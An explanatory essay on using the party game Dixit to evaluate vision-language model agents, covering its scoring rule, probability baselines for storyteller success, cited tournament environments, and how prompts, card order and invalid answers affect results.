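# Dixit as a test of communication between language-model agents

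## The game of Dixit and why it interests AI researchers

Dixit is a party game in which one player gives a clue to a hidden picture and the others try to pick that picture out of a row of candidates. The clue-giver scores only if some, but not all, of the others guess correctly. Jean-Louis Roubira designed the game and Marie Cardouat illustrated the original cards. The French publisher Libellud released it in December 2008, according to the company's *Dixit* page. The box holds 84 large cards with dreamlike scenes and no text. Dixit won the 2010 Spiel des Jahres, the German game-of-the-year award, according to the award's *2010* page.

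AI researchers took an interest in Dixit because its rules score whether a speaker's hint is at the right level for the listeners, which is otherwise hard to measure.

### One round

Asmodee's *Rulebook* (2022) gives the current rules. Each player holds six cards that nobody else sees. One player is the storyteller each round, and the role then passes to the left.

The storyteller picks a card, called the target, and gives a clue while keeping the card hidden. The clue can be a single word, a sentence, a proverb or a line from a film, and the rules also let the storyteller sing or mime. Every other player chooses the card from their own six that best suits the clue and passes it face down to the storyteller. These extra cards are distractors, and each player hopes the others will mistake theirs for the target. The storyteller shuffles all the cards together and lays them out face up. The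 other players, now voters, each secretly choose the card they think is the storyteller's, and nobody may vote for their own. They reveal their votes together, the storyteller shows which card was the target, and everyone counts points.

| Who finds the target | Storyteller | Each voter who found it | Each voter who missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every voter | 0 | 2 | (none) |
| Some voters, but not all | 3 | 3 | 0 |
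| No voter | 0 | (none) | 2 |

A distractor also earns its owner 1 point for each vote it receives. The game ends after a round in which someone reaches 30 points, and the highest total wins. In a three-player game, each player holds seven cards and the two voters add two distractors each, so there are still five cards on the table.

The middle row of the table shows partial success, the only outcome in which the storyteller scores. A clue is obvious if every voter finds the target and obscure if none does. Asmodee warns beginners that a clue may score nothing if it is too descriptive, or if it is too abstract or personal. The storyteller also has to choose the clue before seeing the distractors, even though the same phrase can be suitably ambiguous beside one set of cards and give away the target beside another.

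Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DIXITWORLD*, illustrate the game with a round between a storyteller and three voters, A, B and C. The clue is "Silent echoes in the hollow hall". Four cards lie on the table:

- Card 1 shows a puppet on strings against a dark, stage-like background.
- Card 2 shows a man on floating stairs that lead to a door.
- Card 3 is the distractor that C added.
- Card 4, the target, shows a sparse room with a mounted deer, a calm cat and a puddle.

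C votes for card 4, reasoning that its empty room suggests a hollow hall. A also votes for card 4, and B votes for card 1. The storyteller scores 3, A scores 4, B scores 0 and C scores 3.

Two of the three voters found the target, which is a partial success, so the storyteller gets 3 points and A and C get 3 each for voting correctly. A's fourth point must come from B's vote. B could not vote for their own card, card 2, and card 3 belonged to C and card 4 to the storyteller, so card 1 must be A's. B gets nothing because B missed the target and nobody voted for card 2.

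A player who fails to find the storyteller's card can still score if someone votes for their own card. In Asmodee's worked example, which has six players and the clue "Rebirth", the violet player votes for the wrong card but gets 1 point because the red player voted for violet's card. The blue player finds the storyteller's card and gets two votes for their own, scoring 5 points, two more than the storyteller.

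### Senders, receivers and agents

In communication theory, the storyteller is a sender and the voters are receivers. *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) gives a formal account of Dixit and similar games. The sender has a private intent, which in Dixit is the identity of the target, and turns it into an expression, the clue. Each receiver guesses the intent from the expression, using what they can see and happen to know. Let *S* be the set of receivers who guess correctly, and let *A* be the intended audience, the players whom the sender wants to understand the clue. *A* must include at least one receiver and leave out at least one. The sender scores exactly when *S* = *A*.

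Dixit's rules are looser than this formula. The storyteller earns 3 points whenever some but not all voters find the target, no matter which ones, and so need not have a particular person in mind. With three voters, the storyteller scores for six of the eight possible sets of correct guessers. The voters also compete with each other, because each has put a distractor on the table and gains when someone else votes for it.

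In AI, an agent is a program that takes in information about its situation and chooses actions. The agents in recent Dixit research run on language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more of it, and which can therefore answer questions and follow written instructions. Because Dixit cards are pictures, the agents need a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text as input. Other software supplies the images, tells the model in writing which decision to make, and treats its reply as a move. The players in a four-player game can be four copies of one model or four different models, and each agent receives only its own hand.

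### Why a clue is not a caption

Programs wrote captions for pictures long before these agents existed. A Dixit clue may look like a short caption, but the two have opposite aims. *Can They Dixit?* (Balepur, Nguyen and Ki, 2025) points out that ordinary image captioning aims for a highly accurate description. In Dixit, a description accurate enough for everybody to identify the picture is too obvious, and the storyteller gets 0.

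*Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (Kommers, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two phrases for the same card, which shows a cloaked woman in a wintry scene. A human storyteller in an online game offered "Let it go", after the song from the film *Frozen*, and three of the four voters found the card. Given the same card and the rules of the game, the vision-language model GLM-4.6V-Flash produced "A woman in a long blue cloak". Nobody played a round with the model's phrase, so there is no vote count to compare. But the phrase fits only one of the five cards on the table in the original game, so a voter would be unlikely to miss it.

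A storyteller needs what Kommers and colleagues call calibrated ambiguity. The clue has to be open enough that a reasonable voter could choose the wrong picture, but connected enough to the storyteller's picture that another voter could choose correctly.

### Creative captioning as a grand challenge

In *Creative Captioning*, Kunda and Rabkina (2020) proposed Dixit as a general test of AI. They called the game a "grand challenge", a problem meant to occupy several research communities for years, and worked out what abilities a player would need. A few months earlier, in *An approach to human cognition based on AI player creation*, Iwata, Suzuki and Arita (2020) had presented a purpose-built program that played the game with people.

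One paper defines creative captioning as the class of problems that involve producing and understanding clever, interesting or abstract captions. It shows six Dixit cards and asks the reader to match five phrases to them. One phrase is easy to match because it literally describes a person on a ladder chiselling a pigeon out of a cloud. "A difficult choice among three options" takes a little more thought. It suits a picture of a knightly rabbit in front of three doors, although nothing in the picture indicates that the choice is difficult. The other phrases are "Scary", "Monty Hall" and a line that depends on knowing *The Wizard of Oz*.

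"Scary" and "Monty Hall" are both plausible Dixit clues, but they would divide the voters in different ways. Several of the six pictures are a bit scary (Kunda and Rabkina choose one and concede that another is creepy), so a voter can understand the word and still pick the wrong card. "Monty Hall" refers to a famous probability puzzle about a prize behind one of three closed doors. Voters who know the puzzle will pick the rabbit, and the rest will have to guess. A storyteller can therefore aim for partial success by choosing words that fit more than one picture, or by relying on knowledge that only some voters have.

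Because clues rely on knowledge, common ground is important, meaning the knowledge that two players share and know that they share. Hendrix and Spronck suggest in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Card Games* that a Dixit player's success ultimately depends on judging where common ground ends. Kunda and Rabkina describe a classroom exercise from 2010 in which Piccolo and Guerra had 19 graduate computing students in Brazil play with clues drawn only from the vocabulary of software design. For a card with a rabbit and three doors, a player might say "Strategy", which would probably fail as a clue in most other groups. It is the name of a design pattern in which a programmer can choose between different implementations of an algorithm.

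Kunda and Rabkina split the storyteller's job into finding candidate phrases for the cards in its hand and predicting how many votes each pairing of card and phrase would attract. Finding phrases takes vision, command of language and what they call story reasoning, the ability to imagine a small narrative that links words to a picture. Predicting votes takes all of these and social reasoning, because the agent has to estimate which connections the other players will make, which references they will recognise, and what distractors they might produce in response. In a game with *n* players there are *n* − 1 voters, so the storyteller wants the pairing most likely to get more than 0 but fewer than *n* − 1 votes, which Kunda and Rabkina call a "somewhat bizarre and ambiguous optimization problem".

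The other roles use the same abilities but involve far fewer options. To choose a distractor, an agent estimates how many votes each of its six cards would draw and plays the one with the highest estimate. To vote, it estimates the probability that each card on the table, apart from its own, is the target. An agent can evaluate every card in both cases, but no program can evaluate every phrase available to the storyteller.

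Kunda and Rabkina compare Dixit with two games that researchers had already proposed as tests of social reasoning. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players cannot see their own cards and must infer a good deal from hints that may mention only a colour or a number. In Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, players lie and accuse each other in open discussion. This demands a complete conversational system, so researchers had restricted what players could say to make the task manageable. Dixit falls between the two, because the storyteller may say anything but speaks only once, and the votes immediately show how the other players interpreted the clue. Kunda and Rabkina also expected metaphor to make reasoning about other players even more important in Dixit than in Hanabi.

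Kunda and Rabkina set ten conditions for a proper trial. An agent must play complete games, in all the roles, against three to five people. The players communicate only through card choices, written clues and votes, with a limit on clue length (four words, for instance) and no table talk. The organisers fix the language, cultural setting and type of player in advance. The people are strangers to one another, so no clue can rely on a private joke, and nobody has seen the cards before. The agent must be able to explain its moves. They also assume that the human players do not know which player is the machine, since they might otherwise vote based on how they think a machine plays.

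The condition about new cards is important. Kunda and Rabkina derived their list of abilities by analysing the game and did not build an agent to check it. Hendrix and Spronck's program, which only voted, came close to human accuracy on a familiar deck without processing any images. It used stored clues, written descriptions of the cards and web searches. So a good result at one part of Dixit does not show that a program has the abilities a person would use there, especially when it has a record of earlier games with the same pictures.

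Kunda and Rabkina expected Dixit to serve as a benchmark for one to two decades. They doubted that the language models of 2020, such as GPT-3, would do well. In their view, these models matched patterns without understanding language, and Dixit also requires a player to move between pictures and words. They thought it might be more promising to combine deep learning with cognitive architectures, which are systems designed to carry out several kinds of reasoning within one program.

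General-purpose vision-language models began playing full games of Dixit in studies published from 2025. Balepur and colleagues had five of these models compete, and describe their study as the first in which such models played the whole game. Mo and colleagues and Ahuja and colleagues have since run their own tournaments.

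## What the scoring rule rewards

A Dixit storyteller scores whenever some but not all of the other players vote for the storyteller's card, for whatever reason. A clever allusion can produce that result, but so can a clue so vague that everybody has to guess. Elementary probability is enough to work out what luck alone would earn and how much the result depends on the other players, which helps to interpret a score.

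### Intent, audience and luck

Ahuja and colleagues write the sender's clue as a function:

*e* = *w*(*i*, *A*, *o*, *c*)

The expression *e* depends on the private intent *i* (the target card), the intended audience *A*, the sender's observations *o* (in Dixit, a hand of cards), and the sender's other knowledge and beliefs *c*. The sender succeeds only if *S*, the set of receivers who recover *i*, is equal to *A*.

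The storyteller chooses a clue to suit the audience, but the voters aren't told who is in that audience. So one voter can understand a clue that another misses only if the two differ in what they see, what they know or how they reason.

In Dixit the storyteller never has to declare the intended audience, *A*, so a clue like "Monty Hall" that only the one voter who knows the puzzle understands earns the same 3 points as a clue like "Scary" that gets one lucky vote. Ahuja and colleagues also built a second, stricter game, based on the party game Wavelength, in which the audience is always the sender's own team and the sender wants the other team to guess less accurately.

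Ahuja and colleagues need a separate statistic, the Spark Coefficient, to detect aimed clues in their Dixit games. For a pair of players, it takes the share of one player's clues that the other guesses correctly and subtracts the average share that the remaining players guess correctly. It then does the same in the other direction and averages the two results. Suppose your partner guesses eight of your ten clues correctly and the other players average four. The difference is 0.4. If the difference for your partner's clues is 0.2, the coefficient is 0.3. Two players who always understand each other, and whom no one else ever understands, would score 1, while two who understand each other no better than the other players do would score 0. The statistic needs many rounds because a single split vote is very weak evidence.

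### The storyteller's expected score

Let *n* be the number of voters, which is one fewer than the number of players. Suppose each voter finds the target with probability *p*, independently of the others. They all find it with probability *p*ⁿ and all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The storyteller gets 3 points in every other case, so the expected score for one turn is:

3 × (1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)

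The part in brackets is the chance of partial success. It depends on *p* and on the number of voters as follows.

| Chance that each voter is right | 2 voters | 3 voters | 5 voters | 7 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 44% | 67% | 86% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 94% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 63% | 83% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 27% | 41% | 52% |

With three voters, the storyteller does best when each has an even chance of finding the target, and then earns 2.25 points per turn on average. If each voter is right 90% of the time, the average drops to 0.81. Nothing about the storyteller has to change for this to happen. Replace three middling voters with three good ones, keep the same clues, and the storyteller loses almost two thirds of their points. (If the voters start out below an even chance, an improvement helps the storyteller until they reach it.)

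This makes it risky to compare storytellers who faced different voters or different numbers of voters. It also makes a weak score against strong voters ambiguous, because the storyteller may be unable to produce a subtle clue or may have failed to notice that these voters need one.

Voters are rarely equally likely to understand a clue, and the storyteller benefits from the differences. Suppose three voters have chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The chance that some but not all of them are right is 91%, compared with 75% if each had the same average chance of 0.5, because it is less likely that all three will be right or all three wrong. If one voter is certain to get the clue and another is certain to miss it, the storyteller always scores. So over many rounds, a clue aimed at some of the voters scores better than one that is equally ambiguous to all of them, although both earn the same score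 in any round where they succeed.

### What random voting would give

In a four-player game, four cards are on the table and voters may not choose their own. If all three voters ignore the clue and pick at random among the other three cards, each is right with probability 1/3. All three are right with probability 1/27, and all three are wrong with probability 8/27. In the remaining 18/27 of cases, some but not all are right, so the storyteller scores two-thirds of the time and averages 2 points per turn.

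The baseline is similar with more players, at 68% for five and 67% for six, because the extra cards make each guess less likely to be correct while the extra voters make it more likely that someone guesses correctly. With three players it is 44%.

Most of the lucky successes in Dixit occur because the storyteller doesn't have to name the audience *A* beforehand. If the storyteller had to name one voter and scored only when that voter alone found the target, random voting would produce a success with probability 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 15%.

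The two-thirds baseline is high. Kommers and colleagues took 200 four-player rounds from an archive of online games between people, and the storytellers had achieved partial success in 60% of them. That is slightly worse than they would have done if the other players had ignored their clues and guessed at random, but I doubt anyone would conclude that they were bad at Dixit.

 A clue that means something pulls the voters towards the same card, and the storyteller loses when they all agree on the target.

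A storyteller's failures are more informative than its successes. Under random voting in a four-player game, obscure clues outnumber obvious ones by eight to one. If most of the failures are obvious clues, as they were for the models that Ahuja and colleagues tested, the voters were clearly not guessing at random. Without separate counts of obvious and obscure clues, the same success rate could come from an excellent storyteller or from one whose clues meant nothing.

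### Distractors as a defence against meaningless clues

Balepur and colleagues explain that the distractors should stop a storyteller from giving a random clue and hoping that one voter picks the target by chance. If another player's card happens to fit the clue better, most voters will choose that card and the storyteller will get nothing.

This works only partly, even in a favourable case. Suppose the voters are A, B and C, and A's distractor fits the random clue best. B and C both vote for it. A cannot vote for its own card, so it must choose among the other three. If A guesses, the storyteller scores one time in three and averages 1 point per turn, half of what random voting would give. In practice the average should be lower, because B and C also chose their cards to fit the clue, so the target is probably the worst match on the table.

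The defence also requires a clue that fits one distractor noticeably better than the rest. "A feeling" would suit nearly every card in a Dixit deck, which gives the voters nothing to agree on, so the storyteller would again score about two times in three.

Kommers and colleagues ran into this problem when they scored clues by the original rule in pilot studies. When a clue was completely ambiguous, the judges guessed, and at least one was often right by chance, so the clue counted as a success. In one early version of their method, four models judged each clue by choosing among four cards, with no card of their own to rule out. Pure guessing would have produced an apparent success 68% of the time. They think this is probably not a major issue when people play socially, but they found the rule too insensitive to show when a model had failed at the task. They switched to asking raters whether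 each clue was underspecified, calibrated or overspecified. A clue that supports no confident choice then gets the lowest rating, even if someone guesses the card.

Software tests can have the same weakness. A 2026 forum post proposes keeping only the tests that some but not all candidate programs pass, but according to the post, a test could qualify by failing at random.

Balepur and colleagues included a random player in their games as a control. It picks its clue from a fixed list of 30 that GPT-4o wrote, regardless of its card, and chooses distractors and votes at random. Its total score is a useful baseline for the whole game, but because the total combines all three roles, it does not show how often a random clue succeeds.

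### Voters who agree with each other

So far the voters have been independent. Now suppose that with probability *c* they move as a block, so that they are either all right or all wrong, and that otherwise they decide independently as before. The storyteller gets nothing from a block, so the expected score becomes:

3 × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)

When three voters each have an even chance of picking the storyteller's card and *c* = 0.5, the storyteller's average falls from 2.25 points to about 1.1. If *c* = 1, no clue can earn the storyteller any points.

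This is a practical concern when the voters are language models, because a researcher can easily fill several seats with copies of the same model. The copies share knowledge and habits of interpretation, so the storyteller has few differences between them to use in writing a clue that only some will guess. Their votes can still differ, because each copy is barred from choosing its own card and researchers usually run the models with some randomness.

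Ahuja and colleagues ran three-player games in which a stronger model played against two copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the players had no memory of earlier rounds, more than 90% of the stronger model's clues were obvious, meaning that both copies identified its card. The copies' votes may have been correlated, but independent votes could produce a similar result, since two voters who are each right 95% of the time would both be right in about 90% of rounds.

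Different models do not necessarily vote alike. In their early work, Kommers and colleagues used four different models as judges and described them as a varied audience. Any two of them chose the same card 45% of the time, against 25% by chance. All four agreed in only 14% of the rounds in which every judge returned a valid vote. Competent voters will often agree because they are right, so even the 45% does not prove that the models share habits. If four independent judges each found the target 64% of the time and otherwise spread their votes evenly, any two would agree equally often.

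Votes can also be correlated because of the clues. A storyteller who alternates between giveaways and riddles that nobody can solve never scores, even though the voters are right exactly half the time, which looks ideal.

### How a voter should vote

Voting for the card most likely to be the target is usually right, but it does not always earn the most points, because the value of a correct vote depends on how the others vote.

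| The other voters | Points for a correct vote | Points for a wrong vote | Gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All find the target | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Some find it | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| None finds it | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A correct vote gains the least when no other voter is correct, because the voter gets 3 points but would have received 2 for a wrong vote, as every voter does when no one identifies the storyteller's card. It gains the most when the other voters are divided. The table omits points for votes on the voter's own distractor because the voter's choice does not affect them.

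To maximise expected points, a voter should multiply each card's probability of being the target by the expected gain from a correct vote if it is, then choose the card with the highest product. The expected gain depends on how many other voters would also vote for that card.

Suppose voter A in a four-player game must choose between cards X, Y and Z. Y matches the clue in an obvious way and X in a subtler one. A assigns a probability of 0.5 to Y being the target, 0.4 to X and 0.1 to Z.

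If Y is the target, A expects both other voters to find it. A correct vote then gains 2 points, so the expected gain from voting for Y is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 points.

If X is the target, Y must be a distractor played by one of the other two voters. That voter cannot vote for their own card, and A expects them to choose X. The third voter will choose Y. Because the other two voters are split, a correct vote gains 3 points. With a 0.4 probability that X is the target, A's expected score from voting for X is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points.

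Z is worth at most 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so A should vote for X even though Y is more likely to be the target. This advantage is fairly delicate, because Y becomes the better vote if its owner has less than a 75% chance of finding X.

In DixitArena, their environment for full games between models, Mo and colleagues give each voter 3 points when every voter finds the target, where the official rules give 2. A correct vote is then always worth 3, and the gain from voting correctly when all the others do rises from 2 to 3. In the example, Y would be worth 1.5, so A should vote for it after all. The only belief about the other voters that still matters is how likely it is that none of them will find the target.

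The models' instructions also affect how to read their votes. Mo and colleagues ask a voter to select the image that best fits the description, without mentioning points in the voting prompt. Ahuja and colleagues tell their agents to maximise their score and, when voting, to choose the card they believe is the storyteller's. These two instructions conflict in A's position, where a model that reasoned its way to X would earn more points on average but have lower accuracy.

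### What a distractor earns

A vote for a distractor earns the card's owner the usual point, but it can also change the outcome of the round, which may be worth more than that point.

Suppose the clue in a four-player game is obvious and all three voters, A, B and C, are about to find the target. Each would get 2 points and the storyteller would get none. If A's distractor draws B's vote instead, the round becomes a partial success. A then gets 4 points, 3 for a correct vote and 1 for B's vote, while C and the storyteller get 3 each and B gets none. A has gained 2 points from the trick but lost 1 relative to the storyteller, who gained 3. Under the DixitArena rule, A would gain only 1 point and the storyteller would still gain 3.

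The effect reverses when B is the only voter who would find the target. If B votes for A's distractor instead, nobody finds the target. A then scores 3 points instead of 0 (2 because nobody found the target and 1 for B's vote), and the storyteller scores 0 instead of 3.

In other rounds, luring a vote gains a player only the 1 point for the vote itself. If A has found the target and C has missed it, A earns 1 point when B votes for A's card, and the storyteller's score doesn't change.

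A good distractor can therefore raise the storyteller's score when the clue is obvious and lower it when the clue is difficult. Since the storyteller gives the clue before seeing the distractors, the score depends partly on which cards the other players hold and how well they choose among them. Changing those players may raise or lower the score even if the storyteller stays the same.

### Maximising points and winning

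Drawing an extra vote always increases the distractor owner's points, but it does not always help that player win. In a four-player game, the storyteller might have 28 points and player A 26, with the other two players far behind. If everyone finds the storyteller's card, A and the storyteller both finish the round on 28 and the game continues. If A's card draws one of the other players' votes, A finishes on 30 and the storyteller on 31, so the storyteller wins. A would have done better to play a card that nobody would choose.

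The same distinction applies to the storyteller. A storyteller who cares only about points is indifferent between one voter finding the target and two, but a storyteller who wants to win also has to consider the other players' points. The next table shows this for a four-player game, including the points for votes on distractors.

| Voters who find the target | Storyteller's points | Points of the three voters combined | Storyteller's points minus the voters' average |
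|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | +0.7 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | +1.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 9 | −3.0 |

The storyteller does better here when one voter finds the target than when two do, and better still if that voter is in last place, so it does have a reason to care exactly who understands. An obscure clue is also worse for the storyteller than an obvious one. The voters collect 2 points each either way, but after an obscure clue they collect another 3 between them for votes on the distractors.

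These differences make winning a slightly better test of a clue than points scored. If all the voters guess at random, the storyteller still earns 2 points per turn but loses about 0.2 points relative to the average opponent. If each voter has an independent, even chance of finding the target, the storyteller gains about 0.1 points on the average opponent. The difference is too small to show in a short series of games.

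Total points can be a misleading measure of storytelling. If four players always give obvious clues and always vote correctly, nobody ever scores as storyteller, but everyone gets 2 points in each round in which they vote. The game ends after round 19, when the player who was last in the storytelling order reaches 30 and the others have 28. That player wins only because they have had one fewer turn as storyteller, and all four totals would look impressive in a table of results.

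Ahuja and colleagues avoid this by reporting points separately for storytelling, guessing and distracting. Their guessing score also leaves out the 2 points that everybody gets when a clue is obvious, so it counts a correct vote only in rounds where the storyteller succeeded. In their main set of four-player games, each player was the storyteller 3.72 times on average, so even a perfect storyteller would have earned only about 11 points from storytelling and would have needed the other roles to get near 30.

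### Official variants

The publisher's variants change these incentives in ways that could be useful to researchers. Dixit Odyssey, Asmodee's edition for larger groups, gives each voter two votes. A voter can put them on different cards to improve the chance of finding the target, or put both on one card to score more if it is right. The storyteller scores if the target receives some but not all of the votes. Because the rule counts votes rather than voters, an obvious clue fails only if every voter is confident enough to put both votes on the target.

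A team version appears in Asmodee's *Dixit Party* (2024), a rules supplement for Odyssey. Players form pairs, and the storyteller's partner adds a distractor card. One member of each opposing pair also adds a card, and the other votes. The storyteller still needs some but not all of the votes. Pairing removes the conflict that A faced over the obvious clue, at least for the partner. If every voter would otherwise choose the storyteller's card, a vote for the partner's card earns the team a bonus and also lets the storyteller succeed.

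The variant that gives the supplement its name drops the hidden target. The storyteller announces a clue before looking at any cards. Everyone, including the storyteller, plays a card that suits it and then votes for the card they expect to be the most popular. Players score one point for each vote on the card they chose, counting their own, but they get nothing if nobody else chose it. If three people choose the same card, they get 3 points each.

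Voters in this version only have to estimate what the other voters will do. In the ordinary game they also have to estimate what the storyteller meant, but here there is no private intent to recover, and so no set *S* of players who have decoded it. The storyteller also secretly traps one card, and nobody who votes for it scores, so Asmodee advises players to be wary of always choosing the most obvious card.

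## Turning the game into an environment for model agents

To have models play Dixit, researchers write a program that deals the cards, asks each model for its moves and counts the points. A storyteller's score depends on the voters and the distractor cards, so how the program is written can change a model's result.

### One round as a program

A round involves four kinds of decision. For each one, the program should give the agent only what a human player in the same position would know.

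| Decision | What the agent sees | What stays hidden | What it returns | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the target | Its own hand | All other cards | A card number | The card is in the hand |
| Write the clue | The target | The other hands and the coming distractors | A phrase | The reply contains a clue of legal length |
| Choose a distractor | The clue and its own hand | The target and the other distractors | A card number | The card is in the hand |
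| Vote | The clue and the cards on the table | Who played each card, and the other votes | A card number | The card is on the table and is not the voter's own |

In pseudocode, a round with four or more players looks like this:

```
target = ask(storyteller, "choose a card", hand[storyteller])
clue   = ask(storyteller, "write a clue", target)

table = [target]
for each voter:
    distractor[voter] = ask(voter, "choose a distractor", clue, hand[voter])
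    add distractor[voter] to table

shuffle(table)

for each voter:
    options = table without distractor[voter]
    vote[voter] = ask(voter, "find the storyteller's card", clue, options)

add_points(target, distractor, vote)
save the whole round to the log
refill the hands
```

The `ask` function sends the request, extracts the answer from the reply and checks that the move is legal. Balepur and colleagues request the answer in JSON, a text format with labelled fields, as do Mo and colleagues. When a model offers a setting that forces its reply into such fields, Ahuja and colleagues use it. All three groups also request some reasoning with each move, which partly meets Kunda and Rabkina's condition that an agent explain its actions. Ahuja and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully reflect how it reached its answer.

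Their storyteller picks the card and writes the clue in a single reply, so it can compare cards by the clues they suggest. Balepur and colleagues use one request to pick the card and a second, which shows only the chosen card, to write the clue. A model might therefore pick a card because it has thought of a good allusion, then have to come up with the allusion again.

A model has no record of earlier requests unless the program supplies one, so when it votes it may not have access to which distractor it played. It could then easily vote for its own card, which it chose to fit the clue. Balepur and colleagues prevent this by removing the card from the voter's options. Ahuja and colleagues leave the card on display but remind the model of its number and tell it not to vote for it, so an illegal vote is still possible.

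### Three systems for full games

Balepur and colleagues built an unnamed six-player system. Mo and colleagues built DixitArena, and Ahuja and colleagues call their version Visual Allusions.

| | Six-player system | DixitArena | Visual Allusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deck | 100 pictures from an open-source Dixit clone | 84 custom illustrations | 156 pictures generated by Imagen 4 |
| Hand | 6 cards | 4 cards | 6 cards |
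| Seating | Five models and a random player in every game | Every pairing of six models, plus each model against itself | Four different models out of seven |
| Memory | None in the printed prompts | None in the printed prompts | None by default, the last three rounds in two experiments |
| Scores shown to the agents | No | No | Yes |
| End of the game | 30 points, or no unseen cards left | 24 rounds | 30 points |

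The publisher's cards are under copyright, so all three groups needed substitutes. The clone's pictures come from Pinterest. To make the Visual Allusions deck, Ahuja and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash list animals, plants, mythological creatures, household objects, vehicles and places. A script drew four of these at random, attached a colour, an adjective or an action to each, and added an artistic style. Imagen 4, Google's image generator, then rendered the combination as a "dreamy, surreal painting". Researchers can use this method to produce new decks whenever they need them. However, the objects in each picture are easy to name, which may lead storytellers to give literal clues.

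Smaller hands make the distractors in DixitArena weaker, because voters have fewer cards to match to the clue. If a clue suits some cards better than others, the best of six random cards will on average suit it better than 86% of the deck, and the best of four better than 80%. Storytellers also have fewer cards to choose from.

The stopping rule determines how often each model gets to be storyteller. In the six-player system, the opening hands use 36 of the 100 cards and each round uses six more, so the deck runs short after 11 rounds and no player can be storyteller more than twice in a game. Balepur and colleagues randomise who starts. DixitArena games have a fixed length that gives every seat six turns. Games that stop at 30 points end sooner, and so have fewer storyteller turns, when the voters are good.

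Seating is the other large difference. In Visual Allusions, a greedy algorithm fills each table, starting with the model that has had the fewest encounters with other models and then repeatedly adding the one that has met the seated players least often. This keeps the opposition similar for each model. In DixitArena, each model appears to take two of the four seats in a pairing. That would give it 84 turns as storyteller over the tournament (12 in each of five pairings and 24 against itself), which is consistent with the storyteller percentages that Mo and colleagues report, all of which are whole multiples of 1/84.

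Halfway through a DixitArena match, after 12 rounds, player 1 swaps hands with player 3, and player 2 with player 4, so a model that benefited from good cards in the first half has to play against them in the second. This works only if players 1 and 3 are different models, and so are players 2 and 4. If the two models alternated around the table, each would swap hands with its own copy. Mo and colleagues report score differences under 0.3 points after the swap, but do not give the seating order.

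Balepur and colleagues and Mo and colleagues have put their code on GitHub. The DixitArena release includes configuration files, sample logs and a script, `simple_demo.py`, that plays a two-round match. Ahuja and colleagues print their prompts in full and say they aim to release their code. The prompt headings seem to be swapped in two places, which could mislead anyone rebuilding the six-player system from the paper alone. The text under "Selecting a Story-Teller Card" asks for a caption, and the text under "Voting on the Story-Teller's Card" asks for a card from the player's hand. The models also read that the game ends when the deck is empty, with no mention of the 30-point limit, but this probably matters little because they never see the score.

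### What the instructions ask for

Balepur and colleagues explain the rules and then ask the storyteller for "a sentence or phrase that describes this image". A model has to work out from the scoring rule that a good description will lose, even though the word "describes" encourages it to give one. Ahuja and colleagues ask for a creative clue that is neither obvious nor obscure, and suggest a sentence, a story or a poem. Mo and colleagues go further and ask for "metaphorical and emotional language".

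When the prompt contains only the rules, a vague and well-judged clue is evidence that the model understood what the game rewards, but when the prompt asks for metaphor, the same clue may only show that the model can write metaphors on request. A literal clue counts more against a model in DixitArena than in the six-player system, because in DixitArena it ignores a direct instruction. Comparing storytellers across the three studies therefore mixes differences between models with differences between prompts.

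Kommers and colleagues tested how the prompt affects clues by giving six models the same cards under two prompts. The minimal prompt contains the rules, the goal and a limit of three to six words. The longer prompt adds advice to use emotions, metaphors and allusions, to think about how the other players will perceive the clue, and to aim for two of the four voters to guess correctly. The added advice made the clues less obvious, but the experiment cannot show which part helped because all of it was added at once. Mo and colleagues also compared poetic with concrete wording and found shifts of less than 5 percentage points. They report this result alongside tests of the voter's task, so it is weak evidence about how wording affects storytellers.

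The environment also needs a rule for clues that exceed the length limit. In an early version of their method, Kommers and colleagues cut clues off at seven words, which could remove the word that identified the card. They later let the model try again up to five times and kept the shortest complete attempt.

### Card order and unusable answers

Models often favour a particular position in a list, regardless of what is there. If the target card always came first, a model that favoured the first position would appear to vote very accurately. Shuffling the cards turns this preference into noise, which lowers accuracy a little but favours no particular card. Mo and colleagues confirmed that card positions in DixitArena were evenly spread using a chi-squared test, which measures how far counts depart from what chance would produce.

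DixitBench, a multiple-choice version of the voter's task, can show whether a model prefers certain answer positions. It has 252 questions with six pictures each, so a model with no preference should choose each position about 42 times. Gemma3-12B chose the first position 72 times. Accuracy also varied with the position of the right answer, from 59.3% when it was second to 76.3% when it was fifth.

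Two of the published statistics overstate the models' preference for certain positions. Mo and colleagues report a chi-squared value of 57.7 for GPT-4o, where anything above about 11 would be unlikely by chance. That value matches their printed counts only if one stray answer is treated as a seventh position. With only the six real positions, it is about 15, close to the value for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same correction lowers Gemma3-12B's value from 67.6 to about 28. Both models still have a preference, but GPT-4o's is much weaker than the published value indicates.

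The printed counts also show that some answers are missing. Those for Gemma3-27B add up to 217, which leaves 35 of the 252 questions without a usable choice. Elsewhere, Mo and colleagues report 58.3% accuracy for this model on the same 252 questions. If both figures come from the same run, the model was right on about 68% of the questions it answered. It scored between 71% and 76% in three other runs, which used only the easy and hard questions. A formatting problem may therefore have lowered its score by around 10 points, a loss that looks like a failure of understanding.

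In a full game, an unusable answer also affects the other players. Suppose three voters each have a 90% chance of finding the target, so that the storyteller achieves partial success 27% of the time. One voter now returns gibberish. The program has several ways to handle it:

- If it asks again until it gets a proper vote, the storyteller's chance remains 27%.
- If it discards the vote, two voters remain and the chance falls to 18%.
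- If it substitutes a random card, the chance rises to 72%, because a random voter will usually disagree with two good ones.

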